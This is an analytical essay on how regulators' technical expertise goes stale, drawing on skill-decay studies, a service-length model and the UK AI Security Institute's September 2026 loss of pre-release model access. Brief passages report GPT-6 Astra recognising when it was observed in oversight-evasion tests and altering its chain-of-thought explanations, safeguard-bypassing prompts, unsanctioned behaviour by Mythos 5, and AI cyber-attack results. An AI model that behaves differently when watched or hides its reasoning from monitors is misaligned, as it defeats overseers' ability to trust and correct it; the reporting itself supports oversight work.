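An agency could use much the same method as Tabakovic and Wollmann to check whether its own staff were favouring future employers. It would record who tested each model, what they found and where they later went to work, then compare their findings with those of colleagues who tested the same company's models. AISI is small and its staff have not been there long, so the first results would be uncertain. Second reviewers would also help, because comparing two people's separate findings on the same model is much fairer than comparing findings on different models.

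## How expertise goes stale and what keeps it current

An inspector who is independent of industry can still misjudge an experiment because she learned the field too long ago. Expertise goes stale when changes in the field make it less useful to the regulator. The case for short contracts and secondments depends largely on the belief that this happens quickly.

The argument for that belief is good for some jobs and some kinds of knowledge but weak for others. People acquire practitioner-level knowledge by practising, the argument goes, and scientists who join a regulator stop practising while the field moves on, so their advantage over an ordinary official shrinks every year.

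### Do recruits really fall behind?

An inspector who keeps talking to working scientists can maintain her interactional expertise after she stops doing lab work. Collins kept up with gravitational-wave physics this way for years, without doing any physics himself.

Contributory expertise is more fragile. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles on trained skills that people had stopped using. After more than a year without use, performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, enough to put an average person below about 92% of the original group. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones. However, much of this research concerns newly learned skills, and someone with ten years in a laboratory probably forgets more slowly.

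Some recruits keep practising. Select Agent inspectors no longer do experiments, but AISI's staff attack models, build tests and publish research. Their work is close to what they would do at a company, although they don't train frontier models.

People who never stop practising can also go stale. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review: The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, examined 62 evaluations of doctors. Doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure in 32 of them and better on every measure in only one. The cause may be when the doctors trained rather than how long they had worked. An inspector who left the laboratory ten years ago may be no further behind than some of the scientists she inspects, who learned their methods when she did and still use them.

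### What ages and what lasts

A prompt that gets round one AI model's safeguards may fail on the next model, so knowledge of particular prompts goes stale within months. Whole methods can go stale nearly as fast. For years, developers have monitored models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI found this harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, than in the previous model. In tests of its ability to evade oversight, Astra began to recognise that it was being observed and changed its explanations accordingly, though OpenAI says it still struggles to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. A tester who had left the field a year earlier might trust the chain of thought too much.

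Other knowledge lasts for decades, and an inspector can apply it to equipment she has never seen before. For example, a culture test on a small sample can miss a few surviving spores, whatever the organism. Staff who see the same minor fault every week stop asking what causes it, as happened at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Busy people skip steps that take time and rarely seem to matter. An AI model may fail a task because the tester gave it poor tools, which was also true of much weaker models.

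Research in medicine suggests that important new evidence can appear much faster than old conclusions are overturned. *Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard et al., 2002) examined 474 conclusions about liver disease published from 1945 onwards. About 60% still held, and the estimated half-life was 45 years. *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) examined 100 reviews and found that, within about five and a half years, half had been overtaken by new evidence important enough to justify an update. A doctor could therefore be out of date on the best treatment even if most of the facts she learned as a student were still correct.

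Outdated knowledge can also be worse than none. The senior resident inspector at Davis-Besse shared the industry's mistaken belief that boric acid deposits were fairly harmless, and someone with no opinion about them might have asked more questions.

### How long should a recruit stay?

Suppose a recruit's knowledge loses half its value every h years, so that after t years it retains 2^(−t/h) of what it was worth on her first day. Over T years of service, the average value, or freshness, is:

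average freshness = (h / (T ln 2)) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

In a slow field with a half-life of 10 years, the average over five years is about 85%. With a half-life of one year, it is about 28% over five years and 54% over two. These half-lives are assumptions, and nobody has measured the half-life for regulators.

The formula always favours shorter service, so a recruit who stayed for a week would score almost 100%. It leaves out the time she needs to learn regulatory work, which residents at nuclear plants estimate at one to two years. If she contributes nothing in her first year and works fully after that, the average over her whole service becomes (h / (T ln 2)) × (2^(−1/h) − 2^(−T/h)). The table compares the two versions of the formula.

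| Length of service | h = 10, no learning time | h = 10, one year of learning | h = 1, no learning time | h = 1, one year of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 93% | 45% | 54% | 18% |
| 5 years | 85% | 65% | 28% | 14% |
| 10 years | 72% | 62% | 14% | 7% |

In the slow field, the learning year reverses the result, and five years of service becomes much better than two. The best length is about six years, but anything from four to ten gives nearly the same average. In the fast field, two years still beats five, but by 4 percentage points instead of 26, and the best possible figure is only about 19%. No length of service works well there if the recruit learns nothing new about the field after she joins.

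That last condition is unrealistic, since most people learn on the job. The formula also treats all knowledge alike. If half of what a recruit knows never ages and the other half has a half-life of one year, the share of her knowledge that is still current averages 64% over five years, rather than 28%. An agency in a fast-moving field should therefore value long experience of how research goes wrong, even in someone whose technical knowledge is slightly out of date.

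Economists studying the wider labour market have come closest to measuring h. In *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, Deming and Noray (2018) found that the earnings advantage of an applied science degree, such as engineering or computer science, falls by more than half in the first ten years of a career. They attribute this to new job tasks that make older skills obsolete. If the decline is treated as a half-life, h would be below ten years. But earnings advantages can shrink for other reasons, including other graduates catching up, and the graduates studied were still working in or near their fields. The expertise of a scientist who had left to become an inspector might go out of date faster.

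### AI as the fast case

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) estimates of how fast AI cyber capabilities are advancing have gone out of date quickly. AISI measures how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that AI models can complete alone with 80% reliability, as CyberScoop explains. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, though it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster trend. In an open letter to business leaders that spring, the UK government gave the doubling time as 4 months.

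The revision cut the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, which means that tasks would become about 5.9 times as long in a year, rather than 2.8 times. An official who left AISI in November and kept using its estimate would have expected less than half the growth her former colleagues were predicting three months later.

These doubling times can't be used as values of h, because a tester doesn't lose half her knowledge each time the length of task that models can do doubles. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's warning that the figures also don't show how the rate of progress will change or how models would perform against defended company networks. But rapid progress does make tests obsolete. Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at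 a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had completed before. Once every new model passes a test, the test can no longer show which model is more dangerous, and somebody has to build a harder one.

### Research by the regulator's own staff

The most direct way to keep staff current is to let them go on doing research. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates pathogen laboratories, has its own laboratories at Buxton, Derbyshire. Scientists there run experiments on the hazards the agency regulates and help inspectors investigate accidents. For example, Beswick and colleagues (2011), in *Comparison of Multiple Systems for Laboratory Whole Room Fumigation*, tested commercial systems that disinfect an entire laboratory with gas or vapour. An inspector who can talk to people who have run such a system and seen where it left organisms alive is well placed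 to question a laboratory that relies on one.

The British arrangement has two drawbacks. The scientists and the inspectors are mostly different people, so a research result improves inspections only if someone passes it on to the inspectors. The agency also sells research and testing to private companies, which exposes its scientists to current industrial practice but means the agency may have to inspect its own paying customers.

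At the AI Security Institute (AISI), many of the people who test models also do research. AISI's website has its evaluation of GPT-5.5's cyber abilities and a May 2026 report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. Staff had to work with current systems to write either one, and publishing them lets outsiders point out mistakes. AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes use, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). If those users report faults and suggest improvements, AISI's staff learn about testing problems they haven't met themselves.

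But research takes time away from checking, and researchers prefer questions that are new enough to publish, so a dull but necessary test may have to wait. An agency that relies on research to keep its staff current needs enough people to do both the research and the checking.

### Recruitment, return spells and training

Recruiting steadily, rather than in bursts, keeps bringing in current knowledge and prevents much of the staff's expertise from going stale at the same time. AISI's technical staff roughly tripled between May 2024 and June 2026, so about 70% of them had been there for little more than two years at most. Much of the institute's apparent protection against staleness therefore comes from rapid growth, which can't continue forever. Keeping a settled staff up to date will be harder once AISI stops growing.

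An agency could instead send its own people back into practice. Suppose an inspector alternates two years at the agency with six months in a laboratory or company, and returns each time with her knowledge fully up to date. If that knowledge has a half-life of one year, it averages 54% of its full value while she is at the agency. Because she is away a fifth of the time, the agency gets 43% over the whole period, compared with 28% if she stays for five years. With a half-life of ten years, the agency gets 75% if she alternates and 85% if she stays. Periods back in practice are therefore worthwhile mainly in fields where knowledge dates quickly. Unlike rotators, returning inspectors would already know the regulatory job, but they would form new ties with the organisations that hosted them.

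Protected training time costs less and is better suited to fields that change slowly. AISI's five learning days are about 2% of a working year. In a field with a ten-year half-life, a person's knowledge loses about 7% of its value each year, and five well-chosen days might restore much of that, but they could not make up for a loss of half. Pathogen inspectors might gain the most from such a rule, because their field changes more slowly than AI testing and because travel and workload have often kept them from conferences.

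All of these remedies work better if staff can see what the field is doing now. A biologist inspecting a laboratory has a legal right to enter and can look at its newest equipment, but AISI's testers need a company's permission to examine its newest model before release, and in September 2026 they did not always get it.

### AISI's loss of access in September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. The company had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In June the US government had temporarily barred foreign users from two earlier Anthropic models. British officials now feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

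Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, answered questions about the loss in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI spoke to Anthropic and other companies daily and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 24 September Politico reported a wider restriction, in which the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites an unnamed senior US official, who said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". A British official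 confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. At the launch of Mythos 5.1, however, Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

The extent of the loss is uncertain. Mythos 5.1 is the only model AISI has acknowledged being excluded from. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that AISI would also miss Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September, but neither company confirmed it. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI's test of Astra suggests either that the American policy was new, despite what the official said, or that the US government had already finished its own review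 of Astra.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that weeks of work with the US government and the companies had kept AISI's early access. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models AISI was testing, which leaves open whether it ever received Mythos 5.1. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

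Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 for 23 days when the first report appeared, so it lacked access to that model for at least 40 days.

### Can good testers manage without access?

Forty days is too short for a skilled tester's expertise to go stale. At AISI's February rate, the tasks that models could complete would have grown by about a fifth in that time. Staff could also practise on other models. AISI tests models before and after release, and had tested more than 30 by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament.

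A longer exclusion would do more damage, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, would limit the damage. In September 2026 Mozilla, which promotes open-source AI, estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed American models by just over four months. If the same gap applied to cyber ability, a tester limited to open models would have systems that could handle tasks a little over half as long as the best closed ones could. She could still practise designing tests, running agents and reading transcripts, but she would get less practice at breaking a company's safeguards, because some of those run on the company's own computers and don't come with an open model.

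Without early access, AISI's staff would therefore probably remain capable for some time, but they could not do the same job, because even experts can't know what a model can do if they haven't seen it. If AISI finds a weakness only after release, criminals may have found it first. If the model is restricted, as Mythos 5.1 is, AISI can't even wait for a public release. AISI also attracts staff partly by offering them unreleased models to test, so during a long exclusion it might lose the experts it was relying on.

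### What companies gain from voluntary access

A tester who needs a company's goodwill has a reason not to annoy it. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that De Zoete wrote to Byrne that AISI's "trusted relationships" enable it to test a range of important models. Such trust may depend on protecting commercial secrets and reporting faults privately before publishing them, which are reasonable practices. It could also depend on using softer words or not asking for information that the company would rather keep. Depending on a company for information in this way can mislead even an unbiased regulator.

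The events of September don't show that any company used its influence in this way. AISI had recently published an account of unsanctioned behaviour by Anthropic's Mythos 5, so it was evidently willing to embarrass the company. Anthropic then withheld the next version from every organisation outside the United States, which suggests it wasn't retaliating against AISI. The reported pressure came from the US government. Companies also have reasons to want capable testers. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

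Influence of this kind would be hard to detect from outside, because AISI shares many of its findings only with the companies and parts of government. AISI could make it easier to spot by agreeing with each company, before a test begins, what it will publish and when. It could also announce every major model it asked to test but did not receive. Earlier gaps in access came to light mainly through the press. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that another Commons committee was worried by reports that the institute had not received some of the models promised to it.

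In November 2026 Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for legal powers instead. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, and that Britain will have to "constantly refresh capabilities at the frontier". According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could pause dangerous training and block a model's release, while AISI would supply technical evidence.

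Keeping AISI separate from the regulator might preserve some of the informal cooperation that AISI's staff learn from. Engineers are likely to speak more freely to a fellow researcher than to someone who can stop their project. But they would soon notice if AISI passed everything they said to the regulator, so the two bodies would need a clear rule about what they share.

A British law would also have limited reach. The committee notes that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give companies a strong reason to cooperate on models they want to sell there. But that condition would have given Anthropic much less reason to hand over Mythos 5.1, which it was offering only to American organisations.
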